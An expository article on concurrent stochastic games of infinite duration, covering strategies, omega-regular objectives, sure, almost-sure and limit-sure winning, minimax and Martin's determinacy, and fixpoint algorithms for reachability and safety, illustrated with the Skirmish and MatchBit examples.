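# Concurrent two-player games of infinite duration on finite state spaces

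## What is a concurrent game, and what does it mean to win one?

A concurrent game is a mathematical model of two players who act simultaneously in each of infinitely many rounds. The game has finitely many states. In each round, both players see the current state, and each chooses an action without seeing the other's choice. The two actions together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A play is the resulting infinite sequence of states, and a rule known to the players in advance determines the winner from that sequence. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1950s as stochastic games. Computer scientists took them up in the late 1990s to design and check systems that must keep working whatever their environment does.

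### The model

A game consists of a finite set $S$ of states, two non-empty finite sets $\Gamma_1(s)$ and $\Gamma_2(s)$ of actions available to player 1 and player 2 in each state $s$, and a transition function $\delta$. If player 1 chooses action $a$ and player 2 chooses action $b$ in state $s$, then $\delta(s,a,b)$ is a probability distribution over $S$, and $\delta(s,a,b)(t)$ is the probability that the game moves to state $t$. In *Concurrent Omega-Regular Games*, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2000) call a game deterministic when every pair of actions leads to exactly one state, and probabilistic when the next state is drawn from a distribution. A deterministic game can still unfold randomly, because the players may choose their actions at random.

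Both players know the transition function and see every state the play has visited. The only thing hidden from each player is the move the other is currently choosing.

Several familiar models are special cases of concurrent games. If at most one player has more than one action at each state, the game is turn-based, like chess. If one particular player never has a choice, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker facing chance. If neither player ever has a choice, it is a Markov chain.

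Stating an algorithm's running time requires a measure of the game's size. De Alfaro and Henzinger count the entries of the transition function, which are the possible successors for each state and each pair of actions, and treat every probability as taking constant space. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, add up the space needed to write the probabilities as fractions, which matters when the task is to compute numbers. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, the journal version of a 1998 conference paper, ask whether player 1 can reach a target always, with probability 1, or with probability as near to 1 as desired. These coarser questions depend only on whether each transition's probability is 0, 1 or something in between.

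*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) motivates simultaneous moves with verification, which means proving that a system does what it should. A closed system is a graph, and checking whether it can get from one state to another is a path search. An open system exchanges signals with an environment, so a game models it better, with the system as player 1 and the environment as player 2. Whether the players should move simultaneously depends on the system's timing. In a synchronous system, such as a clocked circuit, all components compute their next outputs from the current state and the outputs take effect on the same tick, so no component can wait to see what another does. The same model fits distributed systems whose components reveal their actions only through the combined effect.

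In an asynchronous system, a scheduler decides in each round which component proceeds, so only one player has a choice at a time and the game is turn-based (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008, *Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games*). The 1998 paper calls the turn-based model "naive". That is harsh for software whose processes do take turns, but fair for a clocked circuit, where a turn-based model would give one component knowledge that it does not have.

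### A small example: Skirmish

The standard small example is Skirmish, which de Alfaro and Henzinger derived from a game published in 1981. Player 1 is hiding and wants to run home without getting hit by a snowball. Player 2 has one snowball. There are three states, *hide*, *home* and *wet*, and the players have a choice only at *hide*:

| At *hide* | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
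| Player 1 hides | stay at *hide* | go to *home* |
| Player 1 runs | go to *home* | go to *wet* |

From *home* the play returns to *hide*, where player 2 has a snowball again. From *wet* it never leaves. The transition function has six entries, four at *hide* and one at each of the other states, and the game is deterministic. If the snowball missed one time in three, running into a throw would lead to *wet* with probability 2/3 and to *home* with probability 1/3, and the game would be probabilistic with seven entries. (The 1998 paper has a near-twin called Hide-or-Run, in which a throw at a hiding player leads to a fourth state, *safe*.)

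### Strategies

A strategy specifies how a player acts after every possible history. Formally, it is a function that maps each non-empty finite sequence of states, the play so far, to a probability distribution over the actions available at the last state. Some papers, such as *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026), also include past actions in the history.

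Once player 1 has a strategy $\sigma$ and player 2 a strategy $\tau$, only chance is left. After a history $h$ that ends in state $s$, the next state is $t$ with probability

$$\sum_{a,b} \sigma(h)(a)\cdot\tau(h)(b)\cdot\delta(s,a,b)(t).$$

We multiply the probabilities in $\sigma(h)(a)\cdot\tau(h)(b)$ because the players choose simultaneously, which we model by making their choices statistically independent. Suppose that in Skirmish player 1 runs with probability 1/4 and player 2 throws with probability 1/2. Then the play goes to *wet* with probability 1/8, stays at *hide* with probability 3/8, and goes to *home* with probability 1/2. Multiplying these step probabilities along a history gives the probability that a play begins with that history, and the probabilities of all histories determine the probability of every set of infinite plays that matters here.

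A deterministic strategy, which many papers call pure, picks one action with probability 1 in each round. A randomised strategy may divide the probability among several actions, which keeps the opponent from predicting the next one.

Strategies also differ in how much of the past they use. Chatterjee and Henzinger describe a strategy as a machine with a set $M$ of memory contents and two functions, one that updates the memory when a new state arrives and one that chooses a distribution over actions from the current state and the memory. If $M$ is finite, the strategy has finite memory. If $M$ has a single element, the strategy is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current state, though it may still randomise. In Skirmish, "run with probability 1/4 whenever at *hide*" is memoryless. "Hide twice, then run, and repeat" is deterministic and needs a counter with three values. "Run with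 probability $1/(k+2)$, where $k$ is the number of earlier visits to *home*" needs infinite memory, because $k$ can grow without bound.

Memoryless strategies are especially easy to analyse. If player 1 commits to a memoryless strategy $\sigma$, player 2 faces a Markov decision process, which is an optimisation problem under chance with no simultaneous choices. Action $b$ at state $s$ then leads to $t$ with probability $\sum_a \sigma(s)(a)\,\delta(s,a,b)(t)$. For example, suppose player 1 runs with probability 1/4. If player 2 waits, the game moves to *home* with probability 1/4 and stays at *hide* with probability 3/4. If player 2 throws, it moves to *wet* with probability 1/4 and to *home* with probability 3/4. If player 2 also commits to a memoryless strategy, only a Markov chain remains. The same approach works for finite-memory strategies if we use pairs of an original state and a memory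 content as the new states.

### Objectives

An objective is the set of plays that player 1 wants. Player 2 wants all the others, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the five objectives that matter most, with a computer server as player 1.

| Objective | Player 1 wins if the play ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | visits a target set at least once | the server finishes starting up |
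| Safety | never leaves a given set | the server never deletes a user's file |
| Büchi | visits a given set infinitely often | the server keeps answering requests forever |
| co-Büchi | leaves a given set only finitely often | the server loses its connection only finitely many times |
| Parity | has an even number as the highest priority it sees infinitely often | waiting has priority 1, answering 2, crashing 3: crashes eventually stop and answers never do |

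In a parity objective, each state has a whole-number priority, and player 1 wins if the highest priority that recurs forever is even. In the server example, a play with endless crashes has 3 as its highest recurring priority, so player 1 loses. If the crashes stop but the answers continue, the highest recurring priority is 2 and player 1 wins. If both stop, only 1 recurs and player 1 loses. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger use this convention. The survey by Chatterjee and Henzinger uses the *lowest* recurring priority instead. Subtracting every priority from a large enough even number converts one convention to the other.

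Safety is the complement of reachability, and co-Büchi is the complement of Büchi. The complement of a parity objective is another parity objective, because adding 1 to every priority swaps even and odd. The four simpler objectives can also be expressed as parity objectives. Priority 2 on the Büchi states and 1 elsewhere gives a Büchi objective. In Skirmish, for example, if *home* has priority 2 and *hide* and *wet* have priority 1, player 1 has to get home infinitely often. Priority 0 inside a set and 1 outside it gives a co-Büchi objective. For reachability, one first changes the game so that play never leaves the target after reaching it. Visiting the target once is then equivalent to visiting it infinitely often, so reachability becomes a Büchi objective and safety, its complement, becomes a co-Büchi objective.

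Many conditions beyond this list can also be reduced to parity. The omega-regular conditions are those that a finite automaton can recognise when it reads an infinite sequence, and they include everything that can be written in linear temporal logic, a common language for specifying systems ("every request eventually gets an answer"). Every omega-regular condition is recognised by a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads the play state by state, changes its own state at each step, and accepts if the highest priority among the automaton states visited infinitely often is even. To solve a game with an omega-regular condition, one runs the automaton alongside it, which gives a parity game whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of a game state and an automaton state. The actions and probabilities stay the same, $q$ changes according to the automaton's transitions, and $(s,q)$ has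 the priority of $q$.

Suppose player 1 in Skirmish has to get home at least twice. An automaton with three states can count the visits to *home* as zero, one, or at least two, with priorities 1, 1 and 2. The combined game has at most nine states and an ordinary parity objective. The automaton has to be deterministic, because a nondeterministic one would have to guess how the play will continue, which depends on the opponent. The construction multiplies the size of the game by the number of automaton states. A strategy that is memoryless in the larger game needs finite memory in the original one, because the player has to keep track of the automaton's state $q$.

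De Alfaro and Henzinger mention that this can be used to check a component's fairness assumptions, which say roughly that the component does not forever neglect an action it could take. One solves a game to check that no environment can make these assumptions fail. Under weak fairness (an action that stays available without interruption eventually happens), the game has a Büchi objective. Under strong fairness (an action that becomes available infinitely often happens infinitely often), it needs a parity objective, which they call by its older name, Rabin-chain.

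### Payoffs

Game theorists more often give each round a reward than declare a winner. Player 1 then tries to make the expected payoff large and player 2 tries to make it small. With rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1, Asadi and Chatterjee define the discounted payoff as

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{t\ge 0}\lambda^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\lambda$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Early rewards count for more than late ones, and the factor $1-\lambda$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. One can also read $\lambda$ as the chance that the game survives each round, since round $t$ then takes place with probability $\lambda^t$. The limit-average payoff is the long-run average of the rewards, $\liminf_{k\to\infty}\frac1k\sum_{t<k} r_t$. The lower limit is there because the running average may swing forever without settling.

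For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the limit average is 1/2 and the discounted payoff is $1/(1+\lambda)$, about 0.53 when $\lambda = 0.9$. No finite stretch of rewards affects the limit average. Reachability is a special case of limit average. If plays can never leave the target, and the reward is 1 per round there and 0 elsewhere, the limit average is 1 for plays that reach the target and 0 for the rest.

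### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning

When players randomise, a pair of strategies may produce many different plays, and "player 1 can win" becomes ambiguous. Someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability 1, yet an endless run of tails remains possible. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman separate three meanings. Write $\Phi$ for the objective, $\mathrm{Out}_s(\sigma,\tau)$ for the set of plays that can occur from state $s$, and $\Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\Phi)$ for the probability that player 1 wins. From $s$, player 1 wins

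- surely, if $\exists\sigma\ \forall\tau:\ \mathrm{Out}_s(\sigma,\tau)\subseteq\Phi$;
- almost surely, if $\exists\sigma\ \forall\tau:\ \Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\Phi)=1$;
- limit-surely, if $\forall\varepsilon>0\ \exists\sigma\ \forall\tau:\ \Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\Phi)\ge 1-\varepsilon$.

In each definition, player 2's strategy is chosen after player 1's, so player 1's strategy must work against an opponent who knows it in full, including the probabilities of its random choices but not their outcomes. Almost-sure winning requires a single strategy that achieves probability 1. In limit-sure winning, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is fixed first, so player 1 may use a different strategy for each tolerance, and there may be no strategy that achieves probability 1. Every sure-winning state is almost-sure winning, and every almost-sure-winning state is limit-sure winning. Neither converse holds for concurrent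 games in general. In Skirmish, for example, player 1 can win limit-surely but not almost-surely.

De Alfaro and Henzinger add three weaker modes of winning, which help describe what a player can still achieve when the stronger modes are impossible. A player wins boundedly if some strategy keeps the probability of winning above a fixed positive number whatever the opponent does. A player wins positively if some strategy keeps that probability above zero, though the opponent may be able to push it arbitrarily close to zero. A player wins existentially if some strategy ensures that at least one possible play is a win, even if that play has probability 0.

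### Value and optimal strategies

The value of a state is the best probability of winning that player 1 can guarantee there, or at least approach:

$$\mathrm{val}(s)=\sup_\sigma\ \inf_\tau\ \Pr_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\Phi).$$

For a payoff, the value is defined using the expected payoff instead of the probability. For all the objectives and payoffs defined above, exchanging the supremum and the infimum does not change the value, so it is the same whichever player fixes a strategy first.

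A strategy of player 1 is optimal if it guarantees the value against every $\tau$, and $\varepsilon$-optimal if it guarantees at least the value minus $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy exists for every positive $\varepsilon$ because the value is a supremum, but an optimal strategy may not exist. A state is limit-sure winning exactly when its value is 1, and almost-sure winning exactly when some strategy also attains that value. Chatterjee and Henzinger use "qualitative analysis" for finding the sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning states of a game, and "quantitative analysis" for computing its values.

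### Four complexity classes

Complexity results for these computations mostly concern yes-or-no problems, such as whether the value at $s$ is at least 1/2, and describe how the required effort grows with the length of the input.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
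- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these four classes differ. In a game, the natural certificate is a strategy, so the space needed to write one down matters.

### From stochastic games to concurrent games

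The model goes back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*; Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games end with probability 1, which makes them equivalent to discounted games, and he proved that they have a value and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies. Two 1957 papers dealt with play that may go on forever. Everett studied recursive games, which pay out only when play ends, so he also had to define what an endless play is worth. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Recursive game*, these games also have a value, but the players are guaranteed only $\varepsilon$-optimal memoryless strategies. Gillette took the long-run average as the payoff and proved that a value exists in special cases. The general case stayed open until Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved it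 in *Stochastic games have a value*. Computer scientists had been solving turn-based games with omega-regular conditions in order to construct correct systems automatically. In 1998, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman brought the two lines of research together by giving polynomial-time algorithms for finding the sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning states in reachability games, a special case of Everett's games. Two years later, de Alfaro and Henzinger extended this work to Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives. Their paper had several gaps, which they and Chatterjee filled for limit-sure winning in 2008.

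## Why would a player need to randomise, and who wins if neither player has a winning strategy?

In many concurrent games, every deterministic strategy loses to an opponent who knows it, but some randomised strategy wins with probability 1. The simplest such game is MatchBit, de Alfaro and Henzinger's first example. In each round both players pick a bit, 0 or 1, and player 1 wins if the two bits are ever equal. The game has two states, *play* and *matched*. It stays in *play* while the bits differ, and moves permanently to *matched* once they are equal. Player 1 has a reachability objective with target *matched*.

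Player 1 has no deterministic winning strategy. Until the bits match, the history is only a number of rounds spent at *play*, so a deterministic strategy amounts to a fixed sequence of bits $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$ Player 2 can choose $1-b_0, 1-b_1, 1-b_2, \dots$, and the bits never match.

Player 2 has no deterministic spoiling strategy either. A spoiling strategy prevents player 1 from winning, whatever player 1 does. If player 2 commits to a sequence $c_0, c_1, \dots$, player 1 picks $c_0$ and wins in the first round. Either player therefore loses by committing to a deterministic strategy first.

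Player 1 can choose each bit by tossing a fair coin. If player 2 picks 0 with probability $q$, the bits match with probability $\frac12 q+\frac12(1-q)=\frac12$, whatever $q$ is and however it depends on the history. The chance of no match after $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$, which tends to 0, so player 1 wins with probability 1 and needs two rounds on average. This holds even if player 2 knows the strategy, because knowing it does not help predict the next toss. The win is almost sure but not sure, since the bits could differ forever. A biased coin also works, but more slowly. If its rarer side has probability $p$, player 2's best strategy is to always pick that side, and the expected number of rounds is $1/p$.

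De Alfaro and colleagues describe the same game as a snowball fight in which player 1 throws at one of two windows and player 2 stands behind one of them. They explain that randomising protects a player against spying. Both players see the history, so an opponent who knows a deterministic strategy can work out each action before it happens. A player with a randomised strategy does not choose an action until the round itself. Player 1 could also toss all the coins before the game and seal the results in an envelope, which amounts to choosing a deterministic strategy at random. In MatchBit the envelope then holds a random infinite sequence of bits, and the probability that it differs from player 2's sequence in every bit is 0.

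### Deterministic play is turn-based play

If both players have to use deterministic strategies, we can replace the concurrent game with a turn-based game in which player 2 sees player 1's action before replying. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) call this the sequential version in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*. It has an extra state $(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and each action $a$ of player 1. At $s$, player 1 chooses an action $a$ and the game moves to $(s,a)$. Player 2 then chooses an action $b$, and the game moves to the next state according to the original transition $\delta(s,a,b)$. The extra states do not count towards the objective.

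In a game without chance, player 1 has a deterministic strategy that beats every strategy of player 2 in the concurrent game exactly when player 1 has a winning strategy in the sequential version, where player 2 sees player 1's action $a$ before choosing. Seeing $a$ gives player 2 no advantage against a deterministic strategy, because the strategy and the history already determine $a$.

The sequential version also determines who wins surely when randomising is allowed. Suppose a randomised strategy $\sigma$ wins surely. We can construct a deterministic strategy by choosing, for each history, one action to which $\sigma$ gives positive probability. Every play that can occur under this new strategy can also occur under $\sigma$, so the new strategy wins surely too. If the game has probabilistic transitions, we let player 2 pick the next state from among the possible ones, since a sure win must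 hold for every random outcome. Algorithms for turn-based parity games therefore find the sure-winning states of concurrent parity games.

In a sequential (turn-based) game without chance, one player always has a deterministic winning strategy if the objective is a Borel set. Bordais and colleagues recall this theorem, which the logician Donald Martin proved. The Borel sets are the sets of plays that can be built from sets of the form "all plays that begin with history $h$" by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. They include all parity objectives.

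Player 2 wins the sequential version of MatchBit by always picking the other bit, but cannot follow that rule in the real game. Skirmish changes just as drastically. If player 2 could see player 1's action, player 2 would wait when player 1 hides and throw when player 1 runs, and player 1 would never get home. The value of reaching *home* would fall from 1 to 0. (Bordais and colleagues characterise the kinds of simultaneous choice for which this loss never occurs.)

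### One round: the minimax theorem

The mathematics of randomising starts with games that last one round. In a matrix game, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 simultaneously chooses a column, and the entry $A(a,b)$ is what player 1 receives. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that for every finite matrix

$$\max_x\min_y \sum_{a,b}x_a\,A(a,b)\,y_b=\min_y\max_x\sum_{a,b}x_a\,A(a,b)\,y_b,$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over the probability distributions on rows and on columns. This common number is the value of the matrix game. Both players have a distribution that guarantees it, and neither gains from learning the other's distribution.

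Suppose player 1 has a single snowball. A throw at the left window hits only someone standing there. The right window is wide, so a throw at it always hits someone on the right and hits someone on the left half of the time. The entries are the probabilities of a hit:

| | Player 2 stands left | Player 2 stands right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 throws left | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 throws right | 1/2 | 1 |

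Without randomising, player 1 can guarantee a hit with probability only 1/2, by throwing right, and player 2 cannot guarantee a hit probability below 1, because each column contains a 1. If player 1 throws left with probability $x$, the probability of a hit is $\frac12+\frac12x$ when player 2 stands left and $1-x$ when player 2 stands right. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $x=1/3$, and player 1 then hits with probability 2/3 wherever player 2 stands. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 2/3 by standing left with probability 2/3, so randomising lets both players guarantee the same value.

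Etessami and Yannakakis (2008) recall in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* that linear programming finds the value and the distributions for larger matrices. Player 1 chooses a distribution $x$ over rows to maximise $v$ subject to $\sum_a x_a A(a,b)\ge v$ for every column $b$. Checking single columns is enough because any mixture of columns gives player 1 an average of their payoffs.

### Infinitely many rounds: Martin's theorem

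Von Neumann's theorem covers one round, but a concurrent game has infinitely many. In 1969 David Blackwell introduced games in which two players choose simultaneously from finite sets of actions in each round, forever, and the infinite sequence of actions determines the payoff. Every concurrent game with deterministic transitions is a game of this kind. According to *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022), Blackwell proved that such a game has a value if the winning set is a countable intersection of open sets. A set of plays is open if every play in it has a finite beginning that ensures membership. Büchi objectives are countable intersections of open sets, since visiting a set of states infinitely often means visiting it after round 1, after round 2, and so on. Others extended Blackwell's result over nearly thirty years, and Martin proved it for all Borel-measurable payoff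 functions in *The determinacy of Blackwell games* (1998).

For a concurrent game with a Borel objective $\Phi$, the theorem gives

$$\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau\Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\Phi)=\inf_\tau\sup_\sigma\Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\Phi).$$

In their 2008 work on parity games, Chatterjee and colleagues write this as $v_1(s)+v_2(s)=1$, where $v_1(s)$ is player 1's value for $\Phi$ and $v_2(s)$ is player 2's value for the complement. In MatchBit the two values are 1 and 0. Games with probabilistic transitions need an extension, for which *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (2009) cites a paper by Maitra and Sudderth. Reachability, discounted and limit-average games do not depend on Martin's theorem because earlier proofs covered them.

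Martin turned one question about simultaneous play into many questions about turn-based play with nothing hidden. For each number $c$ between 0 and 1, there is an auxiliary turn-based game about whether player 1 can win with probability $c$. *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (2022) sets out a variant of this game, whose players we call the promiser and the challenger. For a win-or-lose objective, the game works as follows.

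1. The promiser starts with the promise $c$.
2. In each round the promiser writes a number between 0 and 1 next to every pair of actions $(a,b)$. The numbers form a matrix game, and its value must be at least the current promise.
3. The challenger sees the matrix and picks a pair. The original game moves on accordingly, and the number next to that pair becomes the new promise.
4. The promiser wins if the resulting play satisfies $\Phi$ or if the promises tend to 0.

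In MatchBit with $c=0.9$, the promiser can write 1 next to equal bits and 0.8 next to different bits, because that matrix has value $(1+0.8)/2=0.9$. If the challenger picks different bits, the promise falls to 0.8, and further mismatches lower it to 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. The promiser can then keep it at 0, and so wins. Four mismatches are enough, which fits the original game, where four fair coin tosses all fail with probability 1/16, less than the 1/10 chance of failure that a promise of 0.9 allows.

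By Martin's older theorem, either the promiser or the challenger has a winning strategy in each auxiliary game. If the promiser has one, player 1 can use it in the original game by playing an optimal distribution for the current matrix in every round. The expected next promise is then at least the current one, whatever player 2 does. The promises tend to 0 on the plays that violate $\Phi$, so the plays that satisfy $\Phi$ have total probability at least $c$. If the challenger has a winning strategy, Martin uses it to construct, for every $\varepsilon>0$, a randomised strategy for player 2 that keeps the probability of $\Phi$ at or below $c+\varepsilon$. The value is the number that separates these two cases. Martin's proof combines the determinacy of turn-based games with the minimax theorem in each round, and *Obligation Blackwell Games and p-Automata* (2012) adapts this method to a more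 general class of games.

The theorem does not provide an optimal strategy, even in MatchBit with $c=1$. No entry exceeds 1, so a matrix of value 1 must have a row of all ones. That row includes a pair of different bits, which the challenger can pick every time. The promise then stays at 1, the bits never match, and the promiser loses, even though tossing a fair coin wins the original game with probability 1. The auxiliary games determine the value as a supremum but do not determine whether any strategy attains it, and in Skirmish no strategy does.

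The theorem also does not provide an algorithm. The promiser chooses among infinitely many matrices in each round, and the proof that one of the players wins the auxiliary game gives no method for determining which. Computing values for particular objectives took separate work.

### Six modes of winning and their duality

A value is a single number, and it hides distinctions that the six modes of winning keep apart. De Alfaro and Henzinger arrange the modes in a chain:

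sure ⊆ almost-sure ⊆ limit-sure ⊆ bounded ⊆ positive ⊆ existential.

Each mode stands for the set of states from which a given player can win in that way. In concurrent games every inclusion can be strict. Player 1 wins MatchBit almost surely but not surely, and Skirmish limit-surely but not almost surely. In a one-round version of MatchBit, player 1 wins boundedly, with probability 1/2, but not limit-surely. Player 2 wins Skirmish positively but not boundedly, and MatchBit existentially but not positively.

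In a deterministic turn-based game, a state from which player 1 cannot win surely is one from which player 2 can. De Alfaro and Henzinger replace this with a duality between strong modes for one player and weak modes for the other:

| From a given state, player 1 wins ... | exactly when player 2 cannot ... | Player 2's mode |
|---|---|---|
| surely | keep at least one losing play possible for player 1 | existential |
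| almost surely | keep the probability that player 1 loses above 0 | positive |
| limit-surely | keep that probability above some fixed positive number | bounded |

The sequential version explains the duality between sure and existential winning. If player 1 cannot win surely, player 2 has a winning strategy in the sequential version, but it relies on seeing player 1's actions. In the concurrent game, player 2 can instead choose uniformly among all available actions in every round. Whatever player 1 does, each choice then has a positive probability of being the right reply, so a play that player 1 loses remains possible. In MatchBit, player 2 does this by tossing a coin. An endless mismatch is then possible, although its probability is 0 if player 1 also tosses a fair coin.

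By Martin's theorem, the two players' values add up to 1 at every state $s$. Player 1 wins limit-surely when $v_1(s)=1$, and player 2 wins boundedly when $v_2(s)>0$. Limit-sure and bounded winning are therefore dual, meaning that exactly one of these two conditions holds at each state.

The duality between almost-sure and positive winning does not follow from the values. In Skirmish, player 2 has value 0 and still needs one strategy that gives player 1 a positive probability of failing, whatever player 1 does. Let player 2 throw in round $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, for $n=1,2,3,\dots$, as long as the game is at *hide*. If player 1 never runs, player 2 never throws with probability

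$$\prod_{n\ge1}\left(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right)=\frac12,$$

and player 1 then stays at *hide* forever. If player 1 runs with positive probability in some round, a throw in the same round also has positive probability, and player 1 may end up at *wet*. Either way, player 1 gets home with probability less than 1. Player 1 can still make the risk as small as desired. Hiding for 98 rounds and running in the 99th fails with probability below 1/10,000. So player 2 wins positively but not boundedly.

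Most of these distinctions disappear when players take turns. In turn-based games with chance, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide. Without chance, sure winning coincides with both, and by duality all the other modes do too.

### Simultaneous choice can replace chance

Players in a concurrent game can also generate randomness that neither of them controls. Etessami and Yannakakis, who credit the observation to Chatterjee, use this to replace a state from which the game moves to $t$ or $t'$ with probability 1/2 each. In the new state, each player picks $a$ or $b$, and the game moves to $t$ if the picks differ and to $t'$ if they match. Either player can guarantee that both outcomes have probability 1/2, whatever the other does, by picking each letter with probability 1/2.

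The new game therefore has the same value as the old one. Player 1 can guarantee at least as much as before by using any strategy from the old game and tossing a fair coin at the new states. Player 2 can do the same and concede no more than before. A player who tosses unfairly gains nothing against an opponent who tosses fairly.

*Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) gives a version for $n$ equally likely outcomes. Each player picks a number from 0 to $n-1$, and the sum modulo $n$ selects the next state. Every outcome appears once in each row and once in each column of the table. In the variant of Skirmish where the snowball misses one time in three, both players can pick 0, 1 or 2 when player 1 runs and player 2 throws. The game goes to *home* if the sum is divisible by 3 and to *wet* otherwise. The reduction preserves almost-sure and positive winning as well as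 the value.

A probability whose denominator has $k$ binary digits could require almost $2^k$ numbers to choose from. Etessami and Yannakakis avoid this with repeated coin tosses. To move to $v_1$ with probability $p/q$ and to $v_2$ otherwise, the players toss $k$ coins and read the results as a binary number. The game moves to $v_1$ if the number is below $p$ and to $v_2$ if it is at least $p$ but below $q$. Otherwise, the players start again. For a probability of 1/3, two tosses lead to $v_1$ on 00, to $v_2$ on 01 or 10, and to another attempt on 11. The players can stop as soon as the tosses settle the outcome. The game only has to record how many coins they have tossed and whether the results still agree with the leading digits of $p$ or of $q$, so $2k$ states suffice. The translation takes polynomial time and removes every rational transition probability from a concurrent game.

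In a turn-based game without chance, every state has value 0 or 1, by Martin's older theorem. With chance, other values are possible. For example, a state from which a coin toss decides the winner has value 1/2. Deterministic turn-based reachability games can be solved in linear time, but whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for those with probabilistic transitions is "a major long-standing open problem" (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026).

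A player does not gain by randomising in a turn-based game. At a state where only player 1 has a choice, a mixture of actions achieves an average of what the single actions achieve, so some single action does at least as well. Randomising also cannot make player 2 guess wrong, because player 2 is not choosing at the same time. *Randomness for Free* uses Martin's 1998 proof to show more generally that, in turn-based games with or without chance, deterministic strategies get as close to the value as randomised ones. Adding chance to a turn-based game cannot replace simultaneous choice. Turn-based parity games with rational transition probabilities have rational values, whereas a concurrent game can have an irrational value even when all its transitions are deterministic.

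## From which states can a player force a visit to a target?

The 1998 algorithms of de Alfaro and colleagues for reachability games work backwards from the target. They find the states from which player 1 can get there in one round, then the states from which player 1 can get to those, and so on. Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning differ in how much player 1 must be able to guarantee in that one round. De Alfaro and Henzinger therefore rewrote the algorithms as one formula in which only one component differs between the three kinds of winning.

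### Least and greatest fixpoints

Let $f$ map sets of states to sets of states, and suppose that adding states to the input never removes any from the output. A fixpoint of $f$ is a set $X$ with $f(X)=X$, and $f$ may have several. To find the smallest, written $\mu X.f(X)$, we start with the empty set and apply $f$ until nothing changes. To find the largest, written $\nu X.f(X)$, we start with the set $S$ of all states and do the same. In a game with $n$ states, either computation reaches its fixpoint within $n$ steps, because each step until then adds or removes at least one state.

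An ordinary directed graph shows the difference. Let $f(X)$ consist of the target and every state with an edge into $X$. If we apply $f$ repeatedly starting from the empty set, we collect the target, then the states one edge away, and so on, until we have every state with a path to the target. If we start from $S$, we also keep every state from which a path can continue forever without reaching the target, since such a state always has an edge to a state with the same property. Least fixpoints therefore suit goals that a player must achieve after finitely many rounds, while greatest fixpoints suit conditions that must hold in every round.

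### Staying safe

Suppose player 1 wants to stay inside a set $F$ forever. Write $\mathrm{Succ}(s,a,b)$ for the states that can follow $s$ when the players choose $a$ and $b$. The controllable predecessor of a set $X$ contains the states from which player 1 can make certain of being in $X$ after one round:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(X)=\{s:\ \exists a\in\Gamma_1(s)\ \forall b\in\Gamma_2(s):\ \mathrm{Succ}(s,a,b)\subseteq X\}.$$

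Player 1 wins from exactly the states in $\nu X.(F\cap\mathrm{Pre}(X))$. The computation first removes the states outside $F$, then the states from which player 1 cannot be certain of staying in $F$ for another round, and so on. In each remaining state, player 1 has an action that keeps the play in the remaining states, and always choosing that action is a deterministic memoryless winning strategy. For example, a player in Skirmish whose only goal is to stay dry can hide in every round.

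Player 1 gains nothing here by randomising or by accepting a probability slightly below 1. Let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the game and $m$ the largest number of actions available to a player at any state. If the computation removes a state of $F$ in step $k$, then for every action of player 1 there, player 2 has a reply that may lead to a state removed earlier. If player 2 chooses uniformly among all actions, as Chatterjee and colleagues suggest, player 2 picks such a reply with probability at least $1/m$, and it leads to a state removed earlier with probability at least $p$. If player 2 keeps choosing this way, the play leaves $F$ within $k-1$ rounds with probability at least $(p/m)^{k-1}$. Player 1's chance of staying in $F$ from a removed state is therefore bounded away from 1, so the sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning states are the same.

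The same argument, with the players' roles swapped, covers the weak modes of reachability. Player 2 in Skirmish cannot be certain of keeping player 1 away from *home*, because waiting fails if player 1 runs and throwing fails if player 1 hides. If player 1 picks each action with probability 1/2, the next state is *home* with probability at least 1/2. In general, winning a reachability game existentially, positively and boundedly are equivalent, and the safety algorithm decides whether a player can do so.

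The algorithm runs in time linear in the size of the game if we don't recheck every state in every step. When we remove a state $t$, we find the transitions that can lead to $t$ and cross out the actions of player 1 that allow them. We remove a state when player 1 has no actions left there. This way, we look at each entry of the transition function only once.

### One formula for reachability

For a target set $T$, de Alfaro and Henzinger's formula is

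$$\nu W.\,\mu X.\,(\mathrm{pre}(W,X)\cup T).$$

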